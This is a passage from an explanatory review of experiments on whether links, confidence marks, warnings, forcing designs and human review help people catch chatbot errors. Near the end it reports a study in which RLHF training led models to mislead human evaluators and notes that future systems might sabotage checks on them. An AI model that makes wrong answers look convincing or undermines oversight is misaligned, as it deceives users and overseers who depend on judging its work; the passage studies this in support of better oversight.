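Links also made people more comfortable with wrong answers. When Theta gave a wrong answer alone, 65% of people wanted to ask a follow-up question. That fell to 47% when the answer came with links, and to 26% when it came with links and an explanation. Most people had not opened any of the linked pages, though some had presumably settled their doubts by reading them.

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) tested whether the reassurance people get from links depends on the links' quality. They showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults text from Google's AI Overviews on nine topics, including gun control, inflation and adult vaccination. Some people saw the text without references, while others saw it with links, some valid and others broken or invented.

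Links increased people's trust in the text and their willingness to share it. Whether the links were valid made no detectable difference to either. People with links also clicked more and spent longer on each task, so the links encouraged some checking, but it wasn't common or effective enough to lower average trust in the text when the links were invalid.

Participants generally trusted AI search less than ordinary search, even when the text was identical. Links still made them trust it more. The effect was larger among people without a college degree and people who had not worked in technology, but it was significant on only three of the nine topics: inflation, jobs lost to AI and civilian oversight of the police.

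Li and Aral measured trust and willingness to share, not whether people accepted a false claim. A broken link doesn't make the text above it false, so someone who still trusted the text was not necessarily making a mistake. Their experiment is good evidence that links reassure people, but it can't show how many errors people miss as a result.

### When does a link do more good than harm?

A link makes checking cheaper, but it can also make people think that checking is unnecessary. The net effect on the catch rate depends on how many people open the link:

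catch rate = k × a + (1 − k) × b

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a link for 25% of wrong answers. They caught 37% of the errors when they opened one and 24% when they didn't, for an overall catch rate of about 27%. The catch rate was 19.5% when answers came without links, so on balance links helped people catch errors.

That balance could easily change with a lower click rate. Suppose people who open a link still catch 37% of errors, and everyone would catch 19.5% without links. The table shows how far reassurance could lower the catch rate among people who leave the links closed before it cancelled the benefit:

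| Share who open a link | Break-even catch rate among the rest |
|---|---|
| 25% | 13.7% |
| 10% | 17.6% |
| 2% | 19.1% |

If a quarter of people open a link, the link can reassure the others a good deal and still increase the number of errors caught. If only 2% open it, roughly the rate at which Yazan's participants opened the chatbot's links, a drop of less than half a percentage point in how often everyone else catches errors is enough to cancel the benefit.

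The arithmetic assumes that anyone who opened a link would do as well as Kim's participants who chose to open one, and that the linked pages are as good as the ones those participants saw. If a cited page repeats the error or does not address the claim, *a* falls and links become harder to justify.

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who left the links closed did not do worse than people without links, so there is no direct evidence that the reassurance of seeing links outweighed the benefit of checking them. But the AI in the experiment was unusually unreliable, and people clicked links fairly often. People have less reason to open links when a chatbot is nearly always right, and its few errors may appear beside links that look as good as the others.

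Showing the relevant passage beside the answer might help more than adding another link, because people could read it without clicking. They would still have to check the answer against it, and Si and colleagues' participants found quotations from Wikipedia convincing even when ChatGPT had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

### When the chatbot belongs to the source

People who use an insurer's own chatbot may see no need for a link to a source, because the insurer seems to be the source. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed evidence relevant to chatbots that companies, hospitals, schools and governments offer to the public or their own staff. They found very few direct studies of how people respond to errors from such chatbots. Researchers don't yet know whether a company's name on a chatbot makes people check its answers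 less.

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three things that researchers often conflate: suspecting an answer may be wrong, checking it, and relying on it. A caller may doubt a phone number and dial it anyway, or reject it without checking. Someone may also check an answer and still miss the error, as most of Kim's participants did when they opened links to check a wrong answer.

The review lists all 18 of the studies it summarizes as examining reliance, but only six as examining checking and two as examining suspicion. So when a new design makes people accept fewer wrong answers, researchers often can't tell whether it made people more suspicious, led more of them to check or helped them check better. A company improving its chatbot would need to know which, because adding links may be enough for customers who already doubt an answer but would do little for those who never do.

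Blanchard and colleagues conclude that links help by making answers easier to check, while explanations may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. Their review relies on Kim and colleagues' experiment for this point, so it fits those results but doesn't independently confirm them.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which the review discusses, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, which the airline had argued was a separate entity. The correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website, but a customer would have had to doubt the chatbot to go looking for it. Courts have been stricter with lawyers who filed AI-written documents citing nonexistent cases, treating the errors as the lawyers' failure to check. Lawyers have a professional duty to verify what they file, whereas an airline's customer has little reason to suspect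 that two parts of its website disagree.

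## Do confidence marks, warnings and withheld answers make people check?

A link lets people check an answer but gives them no particular reason to do so. Designers can also change the answer itself. For the caller who wants an advice nurse, a chatbot could print a doubtful phone number in red, warn the caller that it makes mistakes, explain its reasoning more clearly, or withhold the number until the caller has thought about the question.

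On the cost-benefit account of checking, these changes work differently. A confidence mark makes the user think an error is more likely in some answers, while a general warning does so for all of them. A clearer explanation makes checking easier. A delayed answer forces the user to make some of the effort.

### Red and green figures

Spatharioti and colleagues tested confidence marks in their second experiment. They had 120 people use an LLM to choose between two SUVs three times. As in the first experiment, the better SUV was the one with more cargo space for its length, and the researchers set up the last comparison to produce errors. One group saw plain text, a second saw low-confidence measurements in red, and a third also saw high-confidence measurements in green.

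| Last comparison | Chose the better vehicle | Searches per person |
|---|---|---|
| No colors | 26% | 2.2 |
| Red only | 53% | 3.0 |
| Red and green | 58% | 3.6 |

The colors at least doubled accuracy, mainly because people who saw red figures searched again. Each group had only about 40 people, so the difference between the two colored versions is weak evidence that one works better than the other.

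The marks also made people check at the right time. Some participants began by asking the tool to compare both vehicles on both measurements. Among those with colors, 5 of 24 followed up on an easy comparison, where the figures were right, and 15 of 31 did so on the last one. Without colors, 2 of 19 followed up in either case. In Yazan's and Kim's experiments with links, people checked right and wrong answers about equally often.

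Checking took time, so people who saw colors spent longer on the last comparison. Their satisfaction was not significantly lower, at 3.9 out of 5 with red figures and 3.7 with both colors, compared with 4.2 for plain text. They were also more likely to complain that the tool gave no sources, perhaps because the colors had made them think about reliability.

Still, more than 40% of people shown the colors chose the worse vehicle. Checking was also more likely to help in this experiment than with ordinary chatbots, which often repeat their mistakes. The researchers had given the model the right measurements for every query except the first one in the last comparison, so anyone who asked again got accurate figures.

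### When a model is confident and wrong

An LLM calculates a probability for each token (a word, part of a word or a number) it could write next. Spatharioti and colleagues colored a measurement red if its token had a probability of 50% or less, and green otherwise. For a measurement such as 47.2, they used only the probability of "47".

Suppose a model gives "47" a probability of 45% and "89" a probability of 40%. It writes 47, and the figure appears in red. If "47" has a probability of 90%, the figure appears in green, even if the true figure is 89. A token's probability reflects how well it fits the patterns in the model's training, so a mistake that many web pages repeat can have a high probability.

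The researchers arranged for the errors in the last comparison to come with low confidence, so their experiment shows how people respond to accurate marks, but not how accurate such marks usually are. They used GPT-3, an older model, because they could not get token probabilities from GPT-3.5. They also warn that training a model on people's preferences can make its probabilities a worse guide to correctness. They cite a study of programmers in which marks worked better when based on how likely someone was to edit a piece of code than when based on token probabilities.

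How useful warnings are depends heavily on which answers the chatbot marks as doubtful. In an invented example, a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and marks 10% of the right ones as doubtful.

| Share of its errors that it marks | Marked answers that are wrong | Unmarked answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 of 135 (30%) | 10 of 865 (1%) |
| 20% | 10 of 105 (10%) | 40 of 895 (4%) |

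A user who checks only the marked answers can catch at most 80% of the errors in the first case and 20% in the second. In the second case, an unmarked answer is almost as likely to be wrong as an answer from a chatbot that doesn't use marks (4% compared with 5%). If users are reassured when an answer has no mark, they could catch fewer errors than they would without any marks.

### Doubt in words and on the flight deck

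A chatbot can also express doubt in words. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), which is about language models' reluctance to express uncertainty, measured how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases:

| Phrase before the answer | People relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |

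The percentages are all multiples of four, so there were probably about 25 responses per phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "pretty certain" could therefore be partly chance, but people clearly respond to expressions of doubt. As with colors, this helps them catch errors only if the model expresses doubt when it is wrong.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested expressions of doubt with medical questions and an LLM-based search engine. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the engine expressed doubt about wrong answers either in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but...", or impersonally. Spatharioti and colleagues report that such language reduces overreliance, but that its effect depends on the exact wording.

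In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 simulated approaches with an aid that helped them detect and handle ice. Half of the pilots knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw its current confidence, which changed during the flight.

An aid that is right 80% of the time overall may be almost certain to be right in one situation and little better than chance in another, so the overall figure does not help much with a particular decision. Pilots with the live display had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. The reversals suggest that a confidence display can help people recover from an error they have already accepted. But a pilot can feel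 how the aircraft responds, whereas someone who takes a chatbot's advice on a medicine may not learn for weeks that it was wrong.

### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

A general warning is the easiest change to make because the company doesn't have to know which answers are doubtful. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, ran a randomized trial of the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." They asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses in each of three cases. The students then read an explanation of why the other diagnosis was correct, which was attributed to ChatGPT, and could change their answer.

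Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it. Among those who kept their diagnosis, 60% of students with the warning explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51% of students without it. This difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

The trial's title claims more than its evidence supports. Kıyak and colleagues made every case ambiguous, and ChatGPT disagreed with every student, so there were no right or wrong answers with which to calculate a catch rate. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight people usually give advice in such experiments, which left little room for a warning to reduce it further. The margin of error was so wide that the warning could have halved the odds of changing a diagnosis or more than doubled them.

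Other evidence on warnings is mixed. The spoken disclaimers that Bickmore and colleagues tested made people more likely to say they would contact a health professional. In their review, Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and least consistent effects of the changes they examined. They cite one study in which an intervention about sources made people more skeptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false claims. More specific warnings look more promising. In another study in the review, people who read descriptions of where the AI tended to fail detected more errors and relied on it more appropriately.

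A specific warning about the nurse's number might say that advice lines differ between insurers. That would tell the caller what to check, whereas a general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" would not.

### A disclaimer, highlighting and hints compared

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school entrance test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

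One group saw the advice as usual. A second group's advice ended with a reminder to verify it. A third group saw words with a low token probability highlighted in pink or red. The last group got only hints. For the logic questions, the hint was an argument that didn't state which option it supported, and for the jars, it was a calculation without its final step.

These are the results for logic questions on which the advice differed from the person's first answer:

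| Advice | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| With highlighting | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Hints only | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.06 |

Highlighting and hints raised the catch rate most, but people who saw them also rejected more good advice. The highlighting mostly lowered c, the tendency to accept answers, and did little for d', the ability to tell right advice from wrong. Surprisingly, the disclaimer seems to have improved d' without making people more suspicious of good advice.

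That result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Bo and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the disclaimer's effect on the balance between good and bad reliance, but they tested three changes on several measures and two kinds of task. On the jar task, the disclaimer raised both the catch rate and the false alarm rate. It is also unclear how the disclaimer could have helped, since it told people to verify the advice but the researchers had asked them not to look anything up. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups on either task.

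"Catching" an error here only means not switching to the wrong advice. Many people who caught an error still kept their own wrong answer, since only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right.

Highlighting had much less effect here than in the car-buying experiment. This is probably in part because a reader who sees a measurement in red knows exactly which fact to look up, whereas a red word in a logical argument may mean only that another word would have fitted just as well. The researchers had also made some of the advice wrong on purpose, so the token probabilities may not have reflected any real uncertainty about it.

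The hints did not help people tell good advice from bad on the jars. When the researchers counted people as following the advice if they moved more than halfway toward it, the catch rate rose from 39% to 55%, but the false alarm rate rose from 20% to 55%, so people with hints rejected good and bad advice equally often. The increase in false alarms was not statistically significant on this definition, but it was when the researchers counted any movement toward the advice. People had to finish the model's arithmetic to learn what it recommended, and many apparently didn't.

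The disclaimer added hardly any time. Highlighting added more, and hints added the most, nearly doubling the time people spent on the advice about jars relative to their first estimate. People found plain advice the most helpful. Those who saw highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and said it gave them less confidence.

Across all four versions of the logic questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly accepted or rejected the advice than when they were right to accept or reject it.

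### Explanations that are easier to check

An explanation can also help people find errors if its form makes the errors easier to see, as the line through the maze did for Vasconcelos's participants. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied answer length by asking 24 people to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to critical thinking questions, such as whether an argument depends on a particular assumption. Seven of the answers were wrong. The answers ranged from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into three groups by length.

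| Length of answer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% | 29% | −0.1 |
| Medium | 54% | 19% | 1.0 |
| Long | 31% | 21% | 0.3 |

People judged medium-length answers most accurately, whether the answers were right or wrong. A short answer may give too little reasoning to check, and a long one may be too tiring to read closely. Friedman and colleagues made the wrong answers by changing only the conclusion and leaving the reasoning intact, so a careful reader could catch the error by noticing that the two didn't match.

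But the experiment had only seven wrong answers across three lengths, so there were just two or three of each length. The medium ones may have contained mistakes that were easier to spot. The uncertainty ranges for the catch rate are also wide, at 13–42% for short answers and 36–71% for medium ones. These results justify studying length further, but designers can't use them to choose a word count.

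Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, varied the layout of solutions to school mathematics problems and kept the reasoning the same. They recruited 129 undergraduates to look for planted errors in the solutions and analyzed results from 125. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats. The standard format was ordinary text. The other three presented the steps one at a time with colored highlights, as lines of simple computer code, or as a diagram with arrows between the quantities. These three also kept the problem and a summary of its numbers beside the solution.

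| Format | Judged solutions correctly | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Highlighted steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students did better with all three alternatives than with text, and no slower. They also gave the alternatives higher ratings, so this is a rare case in which a change that helped people find errors did not cost them time or annoy them. (The differences in time were not significant when the researchers compared formats in pairs.)

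The first column is weak evidence because nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong, so someone who marked everything as wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. With only one right solution per student, the experiment also provides almost no evidence about false alarms. The second column is better evidence, because a student who rejects everything still has to find the mistake. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, finding the wrong step and time, which is probably a copying error.

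In both experiments, the researchers asked people to look for errors, so the results show that layout can help people find errors, but not that it would prompt them to look. Mathematics also suits this approach, because every step follows from the numbers in the problem. A diagram of how a chatbot found a phone number would not reveal that the number belongs to another insurer unless it showed the insurer's name.

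### Making people think first

Other designs, called cognitive forcing functions, try to make people think whether or not they see a reason to. In medicine, they include checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requirements to rule out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. The study's 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI recognized the right ingredient 75% of the time.

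Some people worked alone. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, and some of them also saw its confidence as a percentage when it was unsure. The rest used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click a button, make their own choice or wait 30 seconds before seeing the suggestion.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing designs |
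|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs raised the catch rate from 36% to 52%. But half of the people who rejected a wrong suggestion then picked another wrong ingredient, and people still did far worse than those who had never seen the AI's mistake. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another. Adding a confidence percentage to the immediate suggestion also made no significant difference.

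Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that forcing also led people to reject some right suggestions. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people were right about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and about 67% of the time with forcing. On those estimates, d' was roughly 0.2 with immediate suggestions and 0.5 with forcing, so forcing may have improved people's judgment as well as making them more suspicious. These estimates are rough because they rely on rounded averages, and the five-point difference could easily be chance.

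Having people make their own judgment before they see the AI's may have a bigger downside for experts. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray before seeing the AI's opinion were less likely to use its advice, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

Buçinca and colleagues found that the more a design reduced overreliance, the less people trusted and liked it. People also rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate suggestions. Both people who enjoy effortful thinking and people who don't became better at picking the ingredient when the AI was wrong, but only those who enjoy it became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement.

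Not all of these designs work for chatbots. A button that reveals the AI's suggestion adds nothing, because people already have to ask a chatbot for an answer before they see it. Making people answer first works for a diagnosis or a choice between two cars, but someone who wants a nurse's phone number has no first guess. And waiting 30 seconds helps only if people have something to think about while they wait.

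A chatbot could instead ask questions about its own work. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for tasks such as summarizing a news article or tidying the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to say what the AI had assumed in one step of its plan. A second group had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

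Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel more demanding. Asking both questions was no better and may have been worse. Yet people thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that relied on a user survey to choose between them would pick the less effective one. The planted errors may have favored the question about assumptions, because a plan with a missing or misguided step usually rests on a misunderstanding of the task. The benefit might fade with repeated use, since neither question had a right answer and people could get past each one quickly.

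### Evidence without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the computer scientist Tim Miller proposes a bigger change. Most decision aids recommend an answer and then give reasons for it. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each option the person is considering, and doesn't necessarily recommend any of them. Miller hopes people will then weigh the options instead of deciding whether to trust the machine.

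Le, Miller and colleagues tested the idea by asking people whether a house would sell for a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about the house, such as its age, location and quality of construction. One group also saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third saw the evidence for and against each of the three prices, also without a prediction.

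The researchers measured the evidence that a feature provides for a price with this formula:

weight of evidence = log(share of houses at that price with the feature / share of other houses with the feature)

In an invented example, 60% of high-priced houses have air conditioning, compared with 30% of other houses. Air conditioning therefore has a weight of log(60/30), or about 0.7, in favor of a high price. If 10% of high-priced houses are more than 50 years old, compared with 40% of other houses, being that old has a weight of log(10/40), or about −1.4. The two weights add up to about −0.7, which counts against a high price. Adding the weights assumes that the features are independent.

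People who saw evidence for all three prices made better decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong than people who saw a recommendation. But they were slightly more likely to go against the AI when it was right, though significantly less likely to do so than people who saw only the evidence for the hidden prediction. So if a designer withholds the recommendation, it seems better to show evidence for every option than to show one set and leave people to guess what it supports. In their written comments, people who saw evidence for every option also drew more on that evidence and less on their own background knowledge.

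The recommendation was hidden, but anyone who added up the weights could work out which price the model favored, because the three prices were equally common in the data. When the model is wrong, its evidence as a whole favors the wrong answer, but a person who sees the evidence can reject part of it. Le and colleagues give the example of a doctor who examines a picture of a skin lesion and sees that the AI has given a lot of weight to dense hair. The doctor can ignore the hair and keep the rest of the evidence, which would not be possible with only a diagnosis.

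Other tests of this idea have been less encouraging. Benk and Miller's participants took longer and were no more accurate when they explored the evidence without a recommendation. Si and colleagues' participants were no better at telling ChatGPT's right answers from its wrong ones when shown arguments for both sides instead of its verdict. House prices may have suited Miller's proposal better because most adults have some idea of what makes a house expensive.

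The main objection to evaluative AI is that people won't want to do the work. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) favors the approach but concedes that it takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation. It recommends evaluative AI for experts in fields such as medicine and law who have time to explore the options and are accountable for the result. Miller also accepts that recommendations may be better when people make decisions at scale.

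Bo's experiment gives the objection some support, because many people ignored advice when they had to finish the calculation themselves. The objection is weaker when the evidence is quick to read and directly answers the user's question. A caller would probably accept a list of insurers and their phone numbers, but not an essay on the case for and against each number.

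## What can users still catch when the AI knows more than they do?

Most ways of helping people catch AI errors rely partly on people's own judgment. That is worthwhile only if their judgment adds something to the AI's, and it may not when the AI is right far more often than they are.

### When does a single answer lead to better decisions?

The car-shopping experiment allows a rough estimate of how accurate an AI must be for a single answer to produce more right decisions than a list of links. On routine comparisons, people chose the better vehicle 95.3% of the time with a single answer and 92.3% of the time with links, according to *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), an early version of the paper by Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues. On the comparison chosen to mislead the model, 93% of people with links were right.

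Suppose an AI is wrong on a share e of questions and its users never catch the error, as happened in that experiment. The shares of right decisions are then

single answer = 0.953 × (1 − e)

list = 0.923 × (1 − e) + 0.93 × e

The two are equal when 0.03 = 0.96 × e, which makes e about 3%.

| Share of AI answers that are wrong (e) | Right decisions, single answer | Right decisions, list |
|---|---|---|
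| 10% | 85.8% | 92.4% |
| 3.1% | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 1% | 94.3% | 92.3% |

The 3% break-even point is only an illustration, because the difference between 95.3% (uncertainty range 89–98%) and 92.3% (83–97%) is not statistically significant (p = 0.33). If the two tools were equally good on routine questions, the list would do better overall however rarely the AI was wrong. If the true figures were 98% for the single answer and 83% for the list, the break-even point would be about 14%.

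Equal averages also don't reflect how harmful the remaining errors are. If a missed AI error does ten times as much harm as an ordinary slip, the break-even point falls from 3% to about 0.3%. A tenfold weight seems reasonable for a wrong drug dose, but not for an error about cargo space.

### Why rarer errors are easier to miss

The calculation assumes that users never catch the AI's errors. This assumption becomes more realistic as errors become rarer, even for users who are good at judging answers.

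Let M be the cost of missing an error and F the cost of rejecting a right answer. The response bias that keeps the total cost lowest is

c = ln[((1 − e) × F) / (e × M)] / d'

where c is the user's lean toward accepting answers and d' is how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. As e falls, c rises, so the best policy is to accept more. In this invented example, d' stays at 1 and missing an error costs ten times as much as a false alarm:

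| Answers that are wrong | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed per 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 27 |
| 5% | 44% | 13% | 28 |
| 1% | 4% | 0.3% | 10 |

Halving the AI's error rate from 10% to 5% does not reduce the number of errors the user misses, because the user sensibly becomes less suspicious. At 1%, the user catches almost none of the errors, but the AI makes far fewer of them.

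Real people probably do worse than this. In visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in luggage scans, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. People who supervise very reliable machines can also become complacent and stop monitoring them closely. Ibrahim and colleagues list complacency among the proposed explanations for overreliance. A complacent user accepts more answers and also looks at less of the evidence, so d' falls too.

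### How often do models guess?

How often users receive a wrong answer depends partly on whether a model guesses or replies "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. A guess looks like any other answer, so users don't get the warning that "I don't know" would have given them without any effort on their part.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, reports a hallucination rate for each model. The rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of a partial one or none, when it fails to answer correctly. In late October 2026, it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a rate of 51% in September, down from 92% for its predecessor, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). The September figures predate the current version of the test, so they are not strictly comparable with the October ones.

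The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, instead of declining, when it doesn't have the right one. This differs from the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. With a rate of 50%, a model answers 20 of the other 40 wrongly, so a quarter of the 80 answers it gives are wrong. With a rate of 4%, it gives an average of 1.6 wrong answers, under 3% of its total. Users therefore have far more errors to catch with the first model, even though both models can answer the same number of questions correctly.

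The test is also much harder than everyday use. The most accurate model in October got only 68% of the questions right, and Artificial Analysis had removed the questions that had become too easy. Someone asking for a phone number will usually see fewer errors than these rates suggest.

### Should a person have the last word?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies of people working with AI. On average, people with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations below whichever of the two did better alone (measured by Hedges' g, which adjusts for small samples). Combining the two tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI and to reduce it when the AI was better.

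Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. Their October 2026 release covers 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 puts the average result for people with AI at about the 36th percentile of results for the better one alone.

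Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the update included the AI working alone, and the results varied widely between studies. Some studies measured speed or creative quality, which have little to do with catching errors. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Still, the pattern is the same in two sets of studies that barely overlap. Combinations of a person and an AI also did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the researchers can't tell whether dividing the work was the cause.

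The argument for letting the AI decide is mostly arithmetic. A reviewer corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, so review raises accuracy only if

e × share of wrong answers corrected > (1 − e) × share of right answers spoiled

If an AI is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors will do better than the AI alone only if they replace fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers with wrong ones. In most experiments, people reject right answers far more often than that. Cresswell's participants did worse than the AI alone on two of three tasks, even though that AI was much less accurate than 99%. But a user who rejects a right answer can still end up with it by checking elsewhere.

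The argument for keeping a person involved is that e comes from questions whose answers somebody already knew. An AI can do very well on those and still fail on a kind of question that nobody thought to test, where a person's own judgment may be the only check left. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, add that AI abilities are uneven, that people may not share an AI's weaknesses, and that future systems might sabotage the checks on them.

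Jain and colleagues tested having people judge only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. People and an AI fact-checker with web search each judged whether 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini were accurate. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

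The compromise leaves the original worry mostly unresolved. By these figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences it was confident about, which no person would have reviewed. If people had decided every sentence, they would have had a chance to catch those errors, but they would have introduced more mistakes than they removed.

### Help that passes on the AI's mistakes

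People can correct an AI only where their mistakes differ from its own. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on 3,957 questions, including whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe and whether a model was lying. Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3% of them and groups of three people on 62.5%. The people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of the questions, so someone who always knew which to believe would have scored 78.0%.

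That figure is optimistic, because the researchers chose tasks that models found hard, and on a yes-or-no question even someone guessing is right half the time when the AI is wrong. Nobody has a reliable way to know whether to believe the person or the AI, either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points lower than always using whichever of the two was better overall.

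The people's errors did overlap less with a model's than two models' errors overlapped with each other. The correlation was 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. Help from an AI then eroded this advantage. In one version, raters saw the model's three likeliest answers in random order, each with a short reason:

| | Groups right when Sonnet was wrong | Groups right when Sonnet was right | Right overall |
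|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 36.7% | about 76% | 62.5% |
| Three candidate answers | 20.6% | about 84% | 61.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the groups corrected far fewer of the AI's errors. Shi and colleagues caution that they can't be sure the help caused the change, because they compared separate rounds of ratings.

The shortlist often contained the right answer, but people passed over it. When the model's top answer was wrong and another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on a test of spotting lies and 16% on a test of emotional understanding, which is worse than choosing at random from three. The raters did not know which answer the model ranked first, so they were not simply deferring to it. Apparently, the model's wrong answers, or the reasons it gave for them, also seemed right to people.

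Jain and colleagues found a kind of help that avoided this problem, at least for a while. For sentences the AI was unsure about, they gave some people its search results and quotations from web pages, but not its reasoning or verdict.

| Shown to the person | Right when the AI was wrong | Right when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.5% | 71.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 64.0% | 79.3% |

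With the left column as the catch rate, d' rises from about 0.85 to 1.2. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised the right-hand column to about 85% but made people significantly worse when the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when the majority's verdicts with this evidence replaced the AI's on the unsure sentences.

The benefit disappeared with more practice. People working alone improved from 75.1% to 82.7% accuracy on the full set of sentences, and the evidence no longer helped on the unsure ones. Showing people the AI's verdict, reasoning and confidence together now made them less accurate than giving them no help.

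### Can a non-expert judge an expert's answer?

Many people ask a chatbot about subjects they could not research well themselves. According to Artificial Analysis, experts with PhDs score 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, while skilled people from other fields score 34% even with web access. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Someone who doesn't know which nurse line to call can check the number an AI gives them by dialing it. When there is no such test, people judge an answer by how good it looks, and training can make an AI's wrong answers look better.

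Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this effect in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This widely used method trains a model to produce replies that people rate highly, usually with software that imitates their ratings. The researchers applied it to a model that answered questions about long passages and to one that wrote computer programs. They then paid people to judge the output before and after training, with bonuses for being right. These are the catch rates on problems that the model got wrong both times:

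| Task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, trained on ratings of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, trained on general chatbot ratings | 53% | 30% |
| Programs | 70% | 52% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. People's overall error rate also rose in all three cases, so they had not just become more accepting of good and bad answers alike. In one case, they misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance.

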